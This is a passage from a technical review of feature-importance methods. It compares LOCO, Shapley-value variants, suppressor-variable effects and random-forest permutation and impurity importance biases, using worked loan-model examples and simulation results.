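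However, decorrelated LOCO depends on the regression function in places with little or no data, which is the problem of the non-existent borrowers again. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain". In one of their simulations, the outcome was $5W$ plus noise and a second feature was $3W^2$ plus noise, so the data lay along a curve and most combinations of the two features never occurred. Decorrelated LOCO came out far too low. Errors in the fitted model also affect it more than they affect plain LOCO, and the known correction for these errors works worst under strong correlation, where an analyst would most want it.

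They settle on a normalised LOCO, which divides the usual score by the part of the feature's variation that the others can't predict:

$$\tilde\psi_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(\mu(X)-\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from all features and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. In a linear model the correlation factor cancels and $\beta_j^2$ remains. In other models some distortion persists, but the score needs only one extra model for the outcome and one for the feature, and it stays within the region where there are data. In the paper's four simulated examples, the score usually changed less than the Shapley value as the correlation rose. Counting that as better depends on the paper's own axiom, so the result favors the score only for readers who accept the axiom.

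When income is recorded twice, normalised LOCO is undefined because it gives zero divided by zero. The $\beta^2$ listed for this case in Verdinelli and Wasserman's comparison table is the limit as the correlation approaches 1. Their comment on decorrelated LOCO seems a better answer here. It says that the importance of a perfectly duplicated feature is not identified, meaning that no amount of data could determine it. They say of the alternatives that "which answer is considered correct is a matter of opinion".

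They also suggest computing LOCO for groups of correlated features, adding one feature at a time. This deals with the duplicate, because the form scores 0 alone but the form and payslip together score 1, the total variation.

### Naming the question

Wasserman is also a co-author of *Disentangled Feature Importance*, whose 2026 version is less critical of how correlation affects LOCO. It treats LOCO's zeros as correct for someone deciding which features to collect or keep, since a redundant feature can be left out. Someone who wants to know which features carry the predictive signal needs a different score.

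The method it proposes converts the features into independent components, measures the importance of each component, and attributes that importance to the original features. In the linear case with normally distributed features, this reproduces an older way of dividing up $R^2$. For the duplicated income, that formula gives each column 0.5 under $f$, $g$ and $h$. However, there are many ways to construct independent components, and the scores are well defined only once the analyst chooses one.

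Sarpong and Commey take the same position on local scores. They think that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They want researchers to report the value function and reference point along with the scores.

This reply rebuts the objection that the scores contradict each other, because each row of the table is the correct answer to some question. For example, marginal Shapley values divide up the inputs' effect on this model's output, while conditional Shapley values divide up the information the features give about the prediction.

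The reply is weaker against Kumar and colleagues' point about duplicate columns, since a conditional Shapley value has no definite meaning until the analyst fixes the list of features. It also can't guarantee that the question a score answers is the one the reader had in mind, and both suppressor variables and the impossibility theorems show that the two questions can differ greatly. The bank's compliance officer may simply want to know whether income drives the model's decisions. For $f$, $g$ and $h$ it plainly does, but LOCO, computed one column at a time, gives two zeros.

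## Proofs that scores cannot answer some common questions

A rejected applicant may want to know whether the bank's model would rate her a lower risk if she owed a little less. People often use SHAP or Integrated Gradients for this sort of question, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither gives a reliable answer.

### Whether a model rises or falls nearby

The theorem covers every score that is both complete and linear. Completeness means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the baseline's. SHAP usually uses the whole training data as its baseline, so the baseline's prediction is an average, while Integrated Gradients usually uses a single input. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

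Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about values of feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. The null hypothesis might be that predicted risk rises with debt in that range, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the scores but nothing else about the model, and may apply any decision rule. Specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

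$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, and one sufficiently different training example is enough. The class of models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, meet this condition, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere.

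A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let $t$ be debt, scaled so that applicants are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and put the applicant at 0. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score as her prediction minus the average prediction. The models $t$, $-t$ and $0$ all predict 0 for her and all average 0, so debt scores 0 in each. Now add the function

$$h(t)=-3.125\,\max(0,\,|t|-0.2)$$

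to all three. It is zero within 0.2 of the applicant and averages −1 over the population, so it raises every score to 1 without changing any prediction near her.

| Model near the applicant | Slope at the applicant | Score of debt | Score after adding $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| risk rises with debt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| risk falls with debt | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| risk ignores debt | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding $5h$ would make every score 5. The score can therefore take any value, however the model behaves nearby, because it also depends on how the model treats applicants far away. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, since if a model depends only on debt, debt must get the same score as it would if it were the only feature.

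The plain gradient distinguishes the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient separates sensitive models from insensitive ones without error, while complete and linear scores still do no better than guessing. This is consistent with Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to the gradient, because describing the model near one applicant is a different task from accounting for the distance from a baseline.

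### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem's weakness is its worst-case standard. A rule could succeed on every network anyone has trained and still fail the standard because of one contrived network. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary significance tests meet the same standard, since their error rates must hold for every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. That is a good reason to deny SHAP a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often SHAP would mislead the bank's applicants.

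They also give an average-case result for models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, the score and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25 and 50 percent. For example, if $n=2$ and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is $0.4a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. The score is positive when $a$ exceeds 2.5, and the slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, so the signs conflict when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

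The proposition's printed condition is too loose, however, because it restricts only the baseline average of $x^n$. A baseline of the single point 0.9 meets the condition for $n=2$, yet with that baseline the signs conflict less than 1 percent of the time. How misleading the score is depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the case.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the model's output. The two tasks were to tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as a check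 for spurious features would require.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

Part of the failure on the direction task comes from the decision rule, under which a high score meant that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model with slope $\beta$, the SHAP score is $\beta$ times the feature's distance from its mean. If risk rises with debt, everyone with below-average debt gets a negative score, and the rule gives the wrong answer for all of them. Dividing the score by the distance from the mean would recover the slope exactly. This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each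 feature's minimum instead of its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. Some published work uses the scores the way the rule does, so the experiment is a fair test of that practice, but not of all the information in the scores. The scores also did poorly on the sensitivity task, which used only their size.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$. They show that a test using $n$ randomly chosen inputs in the neighbourhood never raises a false alarm and has

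$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and they estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000. For the rejected applicant, the bank need only enter a few lower debts and read the predictions, so it loses little by not using SHAP for this purpose. The method is less helpful to someone with no definite question in mind, because the user has to know which changes to try.

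### Suppressor variables

Running the model again can only show what the model does. Readers who want to learn about the outcome itself face a different problem, even when the model is perfect.

Let the outcome $Y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let $X_2$ be noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of $Y$, and let $X_1=Y-X_2$, so that $X_1$ is a reading of $Y$ distorted by $X_2$. The model $f=x_1+x_2$ cancels the distortion and predicts $Y$ without error, although $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$. Statisticians call a feature like $X_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading.

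If $Y=1$ and $X_2=2$, then $X_1=-1$. Both features have a mean of zero and a coefficient of 1, so their marginal Shapley values are −1 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$. The noise feature, $X_2$, gets a score with twice the magnitude and the opposite sign of the score for $X_1$, the only informative feature.

The global scores also give $X_2$ some importance. By the formula for linear models, a feature's permutation importance here is twice its variance, which gives 4 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$. For LOCO, suppose the analyst refits a linear model without each feature in turn. Without $X_2$, the best linear prediction is $X_1/2$, with a squared error of 0.5. Without $X_1$, the model can only predict the average, with a squared error of 1.

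Conditional Shapley values do not help. If $X_2$ is normally distributed, the expected outcome given $X_1=-1$ is $\tanh(-1) \approx -0.76$, while knowing $X_2$ alone leaves it at 0. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 0.12 for $X_1$ and 0.88 for $X_2$.

| Score | $X_1$ (informative) | $X_2$ (suppressor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
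| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| LOCO, linear refit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marginal Shapley in this case | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley in this case | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows Pattern, a method that Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models. It gives $X_2$ a score of zero because it measures how each feature varies with the prediction instead of how the formula uses the feature.

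*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives scores for a similar problem in which two features share correlated noise. Permutation importance, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. (The printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squares that a linear model can't produce, but the correct value is also non-zero.) Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve this, because the best model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative feature. Pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data give the suppressor a score of zero.

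### Does a useful score need the association property?

Haufe and colleagues want scores to have the "statistical association property", which means a feature gets a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that the main uses of importance scores depend on this property. Without it, a doctor who sees a high score for a feature with no known link to the disease may reject a sound model. A scientist looking for disease genes may pursue a gene that the model used only to correct a measurement. A hospital may try to change a patient's $X_2$, which cannot affect $Y$.

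The property would not be enough to make the last use safe. In the example, $X_1$ is associated with $Y$, but changing $X_1$ wouldn't affect $Y$ either, because $Y$ influences $X_1$ and not the other way round. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the property as necessary but not sufficient.

On the opposing view, the scores are correct. The model adds $x_2$ to its output, so a method for describing the model should report this. The marginal Shapley value of 2 is exactly how much the output would drop if we replaced $x_2 = 2$ with the feature's average. Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal values supports this view. On this view, a reader is mistaken only in taking the score as evidence that $X_2$ is related to $Y$.

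Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, and that a developer removing unused inputs may want this. A score with the association property would be harmful here, because the developer might drop $X_2$ after seeing its score of zero, and the error of a refitted linear model would then rise from 0 to 0.5.

The two sides also mean different things by changing $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues state that interventions on $X_2$ would not affect the model's output. This is true of interventions in the world, where raising $X_2$ by 1 lowers $X_1$ by 1 and the sum stays the same. But editing only $X_2$ in the data record does change the output. An auditor of a hiring model could care about either kind of change. If $X_2$ were a protected attribute, the model's predictions would be independent of it across real candidates, but editing it on one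 candidate's form would change her prediction.

A stronger objection to the property is that it rules out credit for interactions. If the outcome is the product of two fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, neither coin alone is associated with the outcome. The property therefore requires a score of zero for both, although together they determine the outcome completely. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention that scientists hope to discover unknown interactions between genes with these methods. The property is a reasonable safeguard against false leads, but it is too strict as a general requirement for discovery.

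### A repair that needs causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a paper on "causal context" Shapley values, try to remove credit for suppressors while keeping it for interactions. Their example is a blood glucose test for diabetes in a patient who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose follows

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Suppose the reading is 130. After a 25-gram breakfast, the expected reading is 95 without diabetes and 135 with it, so the patient is probably diabetic. After a 110-gram breakfast the expected readings are 129 and 169, so she probably isn't. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative Shapley value when it is high, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

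The negative value arises because Shapley's formula compares what $C$ adds once $G$ is known. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose, so among people with the same reading they become negatively associated. This is called collider bias. The remedy is to set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. For a set $S$ of other features, cc-Shapley replaces the usual difference with

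$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(S)\big]$$

and then averages over sets with the usual Shapley weights. If somebody fixes the glucose level artificially, it no longer reflects either breakfast or diabetes, so knowing $C$ reveals nothing about $Y$ and carbohydrate scores zero. Glucose is still judged in the light of what the patient ate, so the information about breakfast now counts towards the glucose score.

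Martin and Haufe prove that any feature whose causal connections give it no association with the outcome gets a score of zero, whatever the other features are. In the coin example both coins cause the outcome, so both still get credit. (Their printed version uses coins worth 0 and 1. Each of those is in fact associated with the product, so the example needs the values +1 and −1.)

For $X_1=Y-X_2$, again with normal noise and the case $Y=1$, $X_2=2$, the cc-Shapley values are 0.12 for $X_1$ and 0 for the suppressor $X_2$. These two scores no longer add up to the prediction of 1. cc-Shapley corrects the scores as a description of the data, but its formula contains $Y$ and not the trained model $f$, so a bank would need other scores to learn what its own model does.

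The method's main drawback is that someone must know which features influence which. In their tests on simulated linear systems, Martin and Haufe used an algorithm to recover this structure from data. Such algorithms work only under particular assumptions, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the general case often requires expert knowledge. They also assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables. The method also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

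They tried the method on one real dataset, which records protein levels in cells and has a published causal diagram. Ordinary Shapley values gave the protein PKC a mixed or negative relation to the target protein. The cc-Shapley values gave it a slightly positive one, which matches PKC's association with the target when other proteins are ignored. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins.

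### No stable ranking of interchangeable features

Another impossibility result applies when the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of correlated features by global importance. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it ranks every pair without ties. This is a different property from the completeness that requires scores to add up to a prediction.

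Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features oppositely. The duplicated income column from the last section shows why. Permutation importance ranks the form first for the model that uses only the form, and the payslip first for the model that uses only the payslip. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say the form. If the ranking is stable, it puts the form first for both models, so it is not faithful to the second. Putting the payslip first would make it unfaithful to the first model instead. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

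The proof applies only if such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must exist when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the roles of the two features in a model that scores one higher then gives an equally accurate model that scores the other higher. If training treats the two columns alike, each ranking comes up half the time.

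Real features are rarely interchangeable, and retraining reverses their order less often as they become easier to tell apart. In their simulations with two features correlated at 0.7, retraining reversed the order about half the time when both had the same effect, and never when the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.95, it reversed the order about half the time even with that difference. Their results for a correlation of 0.9 conflict, because one table reports reversals 48 percent of the time for a difference of 0.2 and another reports none. They also found unstable pairs in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, using a reversal rate of 10 percent as the threshold.

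These reversals are a problem for a model-level reading only if someone expects different models to have the same ranking. If one model uses the form and another uses the payslip, faithful scores should differ between them. The theorem is a bigger problem for data-level readings, where an analyst reports one model's ranking as a fact about borrowers.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP values from several independently trained models, typically 25, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. For the duplicated income, DASH sensibly rates the form and payslip as equally important. But the average may not describe the model the bank deployed, so a rejected applicant would still need that model's own scores.

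They also argue that switching to conditional SHAP values doesn't avoid the problem if the features have equal effects. That claim is false for exact duplicates, because duplicates get equal conditional values under every model that agrees on the real borrowers. If the features are imperfectly correlated, the mirror-image argument does apply, as long as some model gives them different scores. Their experiment on this used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which they concede does not exactly implement conditional SHAP.

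The paper wrongly cites Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what such scores fail to reveal.

### Logically irrelevant features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. A set of an applicant's features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same, however the other features vary. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it, and irrelevant otherwise.

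A small loan model shows how the two can disagree. It gives every applicant with a guarantor a 15 percent risk of default. Without a guarantor, it gives homeowners 5 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and half own a home, independently of each other, so the average prediction is 20 percent. An applicant who has both gets 15 percent. Her guarantor alone guarantees this prediction, so home ownership is irrelevant. Her Shapley values are

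$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}}=\tfrac12(15-20)+\tfrac12(15-10)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{home}}=\tfrac12(10-20)+\tfrac12(15-15)=-5$$

The only feature that affects her prediction gets a score of zero, because it lowers the expected risk by 5 points when revealed first and raises it by 5 when revealed second. The other feature, which makes no difference to her prediction, gets all the credit. The exact zero is a coincidence, but ranking the features by the size of their scores would be wrong with other numbers too. If 60 percent of applicants owned homes, the feature that matters would score 1 and the other would score −4.

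Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs, including those with a limit on how fast the output can change.

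A defender of SHAP can reply that −5 is the correct answer to a different question. If the guarantor is unknown, learning that the applicant owns a home lowers her expected risk from 20 percent to 10, and Shapley values are supposed to count such changes. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the related objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by noting that it uses the established one from Lundberg and Lee. It also reports that the scores do not correlate with the information from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction. This weakens the reply for anyone using SHAP for recourse. In the loan model, the applicant's prediction can change only if she loses her guarantor, but her SHAP scores draw attention to her home.

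The fault lies in the value function, not in Shapley's way of dividing credit. If the payoff is 1 when the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, the same formula gives the guarantor 1 and home ownership 0. The 2024 paper also mentions work on correcting SHAP scores, so these critics do not regard every use of Shapley values as hopeless.

Logical relevance also has limits as a standard for importance. It is all or nothing, so a feature that affects the prediction only in one extremely rare combination of feature values is as relevant as one that affects it constantly. If the output is a continuous number that must stay exactly the same, nearly every feature in the formula may count as relevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to further research to determine how common the affected functions are.

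## Simulations of random forest and permutation importance

Researchers can't check an importance score computed from a real bank's records, because they don't know the correct score. In a simulation, they generate the records and decide which features affect the outcome, then compare the scores with that decision. Simulations of random forests have revealed errors that come from how the software grows trees and shuffles columns, so an analyst can get the wrong score even when they know exactly what it should mean.

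### Five features that predict nothing

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases and gave each a yes-or-no outcome at random, with equal probability. Each case had five features, unrelated to the outcome or to each other. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely categories. In loan records these might be an income figure, a yes-or-no answer, and codes for region, occupation and branch. The researchers grew a forest, computed the scores, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 new datasets. Since all five features were useless for predicting the outcome, their average scores should have been equal.

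Impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five features, as it should, but it varied most from run to run for the feature with 20 categories. An analyst has only one dataset, so a useless branch code could easily get a high score.

In a second experiment, the two-category feature did affect the outcome. The average impurity importance of this feature was only slightly higher than when it had been useless, and the measure failed to pick it out even when the effect was strongest. Permutation importance gave it the highest average score, but not always the highest score in a single run:

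| Rate of the outcome in the two categories | Informative feature ranked first, standard forest | Informative feature ranked first, corrected forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% and 55% | 19% of runs | 37% of runs |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With five features, a random guess is right 20 percent of the time, so the standard forest did no better than guessing for the weakest effect.

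### Candidate splits and bootstrap samples

The bias in impurity importance arises because a tree tries every available split of the cases and keeps the one that lowers impurity most. A feature with two categories allows one split, while a feature with $k$ categories allows $2^{k-1}-1$, which is 7 for four categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. A continuous feature with 120 different values allows 119. Every split separates the outcomes a little by chance, and the best of 511 chance results usually beats a single one. Impurity importance includes this chance improvement because it is measured on the same cases that the tree used to choose the split. This is the selection effect of regressional Goodhart, occurring during training.

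Permutation importance avoids this on average, because forests normally compute it on the cases that a tree did not train on. But the trees still split on the many-category feature more often and nearer the top, where a split affects more cases. Shuffling that feature therefore changes many predictions, improving some and worsening others, so its score varies more.

The other cause is the bootstrap. Each tree in a standard forest trains on a sample of the same size as the data, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear two or three times and about 37 percent are left out. Even unrelated columns look slightly associated in any finite dataset, and resampling adds a second chance deviation of about the same size. Strobl and colleagues demonstrated this with chi-squared tests of association between categorical columns. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the original data but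 moved towards 0 on bootstrap samples, most of all for features with many categories.

In large samples, the bootstrap doubles the average chi-squared statistic of a feature unrelated to the outcome. A test at the 5 percent level then gives a false positive about 17 percent of the time for a feature with two categories and about 72 percent of the time for one with twenty. Collecting more data does not help, because the bootstrap sample grows with the dataset.

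The corrected forest in the table changes both steps. It chooses the splitting feature by the p-value of an independence test, which accounts for the number of categories, and it trains each tree on 63.2 percent of the cases, drawn without replacement. Strobl and colleagues found both changes necessary. Drawing without replacement alone did little to correct the standard forest, and the new splitting rule still favoured features with many categories when they combined it with the bootstrap.

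The corrected forest is slower, taking 4.8 seconds on 876 sites in plant RNA where the standard one took about 0.2. It predicted better in the simulation: for the strongest effect, its error rate was 34 percent, compared with 40 for the standard forest and a best possible rate of 30. On the plant data, the importance scores largely agreed with an earlier analysis that had used impurity importance, so the bias does not invalidate every application. The bias also does not arise when all the features are continuous or all have the same number of categories.

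### Correcting impurity importance directly

Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, keep the standard splitting rule and subtract the bias afterwards. They give each feature a shuffled copy, which has the same categories in the same proportions but no connection to the outcome. The copies compete with the real features for splits, and any impurity importance that a copy earns must be luck. The corrected score is

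$$\text{AIR}_j=I_j-I_{j}^{\text{copy}}$$

where AIR stands for actual impurity reduction. An earlier version of the idea doubled the size of the dataset and averaged over hundreds of forests. Nembrini and colleagues need only one forest, because they shuffle the row numbers once and look up the copies' values as required.

In simulations with useless features, the corrected scores centred on zero however many categories the features had. On an Alzheimer's dataset with 380,157 genetic markers, the method took 9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for ordinary impurity importance and 6 hours for permutation importance.

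Splits on shuffled copies are useless for prediction, so Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest for prediction. The importance scores then come from a different forest than the predictions do. The correction also does not remove the variation between runs, which still increased with the number of possible splits in their mixed-type simulation. They did not test the method on correlated features.

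### How shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Correlated features cause problems for permutation importance even when all the features are continuous. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on datasets of 2,000 cases each and ranked the features by permutation importance. When the features were independent, the rankings followed the order of the coefficients for all three kinds of model.

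The researchers then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 without changing the coefficients. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

A smaller simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows why. The outcome equals $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. For example, $x_1$ could be income and $x_2$ a credit limit that closely follows income, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a borrower has an income of 0.1 and a limit of 0.1. Shuffling the limits keeps her income the same but gives her another borrower's limit, say 0.9. Almost no one in the training data has such a low income and such a high limit.

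Each tree still places her in one of its final groups and predicts the average outcome of the training cases there. A tree that split borrowers by income puts her with other low earners and predicts about 0.1. One that split them by credit limit puts her with people who have high limits, nearly all of whom earn a lot, and predicts about 0.9. The forest averages these predictions, so its own falls somewhere in between. The correct answer is still 0.1, so the prediction error for her rises, and the credit limit gets a positive score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

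Some trees split on the limit because a forest uses only a random subset of the features at each split. When that subset excludes income, the limit is an excellent substitute. This does no harm within the range of real borrowers, because both features lead to the same prediction.

Neural networks go wrong in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on this kind of data and found that their predictions varied far more in the empty corners than among the real cases. This variation increases the squared error after a feature is shuffled, which makes the feature look more important.

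Extrapolation explains how a useless feature gets credit, but not why two correlated features with equal effects both score too high. Hooker and Mentch suggest that such a pair forms a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on it more often and follow it more closely near the extremes. In a variant of the ten-feature simulation, the excess importance disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak, but remained with 5,000 cases when the correlation was strong.

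The linear models had an advantage because the true relationship was linear, so their predictions remained correct where there were no data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the same test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and found less distortion with neural networks. Their networks explained 99 percent of the variation in new data, and the correlated pair scored about the same as if the features had been independent. Only the forests inflated the pair's scores. The error from extrapolation therefore depends on how the particular model predicts outside its data, which an analyst cannot tell from its accuracy on real cases.

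### Bias or benefit?

Calling the pair's scores too high assumes that scores should follow the coefficients. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) question this assumption in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. They simulated twelve features. The first four were correlated with one another at 0.9 and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and five zeros.

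The fourth feature had no effect of its own, but because it was correlated with the first three, its correlation with the outcome was about 0.79. The fifth had a coefficient of −5 but a correlation with the outcome of only −0.36. The fourth is therefore a much better choice when only one feature can be used, as at a tree's first split, where the tree compares the features one at a time.

The permutation scores from the forests fell between these one-feature associations and the coefficients. Nicodemus and colleagues consider this a bias or a benefit depending on the purpose of the study. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic markers together, so the neighbours of a causal marker can also score highly. Those high scores help in a genome-wide study, where the first step is to find the right region, but they would be misleading in a smaller study meant to identify the causal marker itself.

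This is a fair defence of using the scores for screening, but it doesn't settle what a particular score means. The mixture of association and coefficient in the scores depended on how many features the forest considered at each split. With one feature, correlated features scored well almost regardless of their coefficients, while with eight the scores were closer to the coefficients. Analysts usually choose this setting for accuracy, but it also changes what the scores measure.

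Nicodemus and colleagues also examined the case where no feature affected the outcome. The correlated features scored higher than the rest by about 0.014 at most, a difference Nicodemus and colleagues considered negligible. But a small difference can still produce false positives in a significance test. In *ShadowVIMP*, Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) applied two existing selection methods, Boruta and rfvimptest, to datasets of 100 cases with the same twelve features and a scrambled outcome. Both methods compare a feature's score with those of shuffled versions. Boruta wrongly selected each correlated feature in 34 to 37 percent of the datasets, and rfvimptest in 27 to 38 percent. For the uncorrelated features, the rates were 4 to 11 percent.

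Müller and colleagues attribute this to shuffling each column separately, which destroys its correlations with the others, so the shuffled copies lose the small excess in score that the originals still have. Their method, ShadowVIMP, shuffles whole rows of copies together, which preserves the correlations among the copies. It wrongly selected individual features in only 2 to 8 percent of the datasets.

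They also reran the 2007 design, in which features have 2 to 20 categories. Boruta compares every feature with the highest-scoring copy, and a copy with 20 categories often scores high by luck. Boruta found the one informative feature in 47 percent of the datasets, and ShadowVIMP found it in 96 percent. To do this, ShadowVIMP fits over a thousand forests per analysis. With 5,000 features it took about 20 minutes, while the fastest alternative took less than one minute.

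### Shuffling among similar cases

The conditional shuffle is the most direct remedy for extrapolation. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, motivate it with hospital records. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. Shuffling the complications column breaks its link with deaths and also its link with severity of illness, and the score can rise because of either. Stated as a statistical test, the ordinary shuffle has the null hypothesis that $X_j$ is independent of both the outcome $Y$ and the other features $Z$. A conditional shuffle replaces this with

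$$X_j\perp Y\mid Z$$

which says that $X_j$ is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same values of the other features.

Cases rarely match exactly on every other feature, so the method groups similar cases instead. For each tree, it divides the cases into cells using the tree's cutpoints for the features correlated with $X_j$, then shuffles $X_j$ within each cell. For example, it shuffles credit limits only among borrowers with similar incomes.

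On the twelve-feature design, which Nicodemus and colleagues later reused, the conditional scores followed the coefficients much more closely than the ordinary scores did. The correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored somewhat too high, because the shuffle takes place after training and cannot undo the trees' tendency to select those features.

Nicodemus and colleagues found instead that the independent features with a coefficient of −5 got higher conditional scores than the correlated ones with a coefficient of 5. They regarded this as an inflation, but it follows from the definition, because an exact conditional shuffle, like LOCO, counts only the variation in a feature that the other features cannot predict. For each of the four correlated features, that is 13 percent of the variance, so the independent features should score more than seven times as high. The nearly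 equal scores in the 2008 paper suggest that its cells were too coarse to hold the other features fixed.

The method is so slow that Nicodemus and colleagues could run it on only 500 of their 2,000 cases. The analyst also has to decide which features to condition on. Strobl and colleagues chose those with a correlation of at least 0.2.

### Refitting the model

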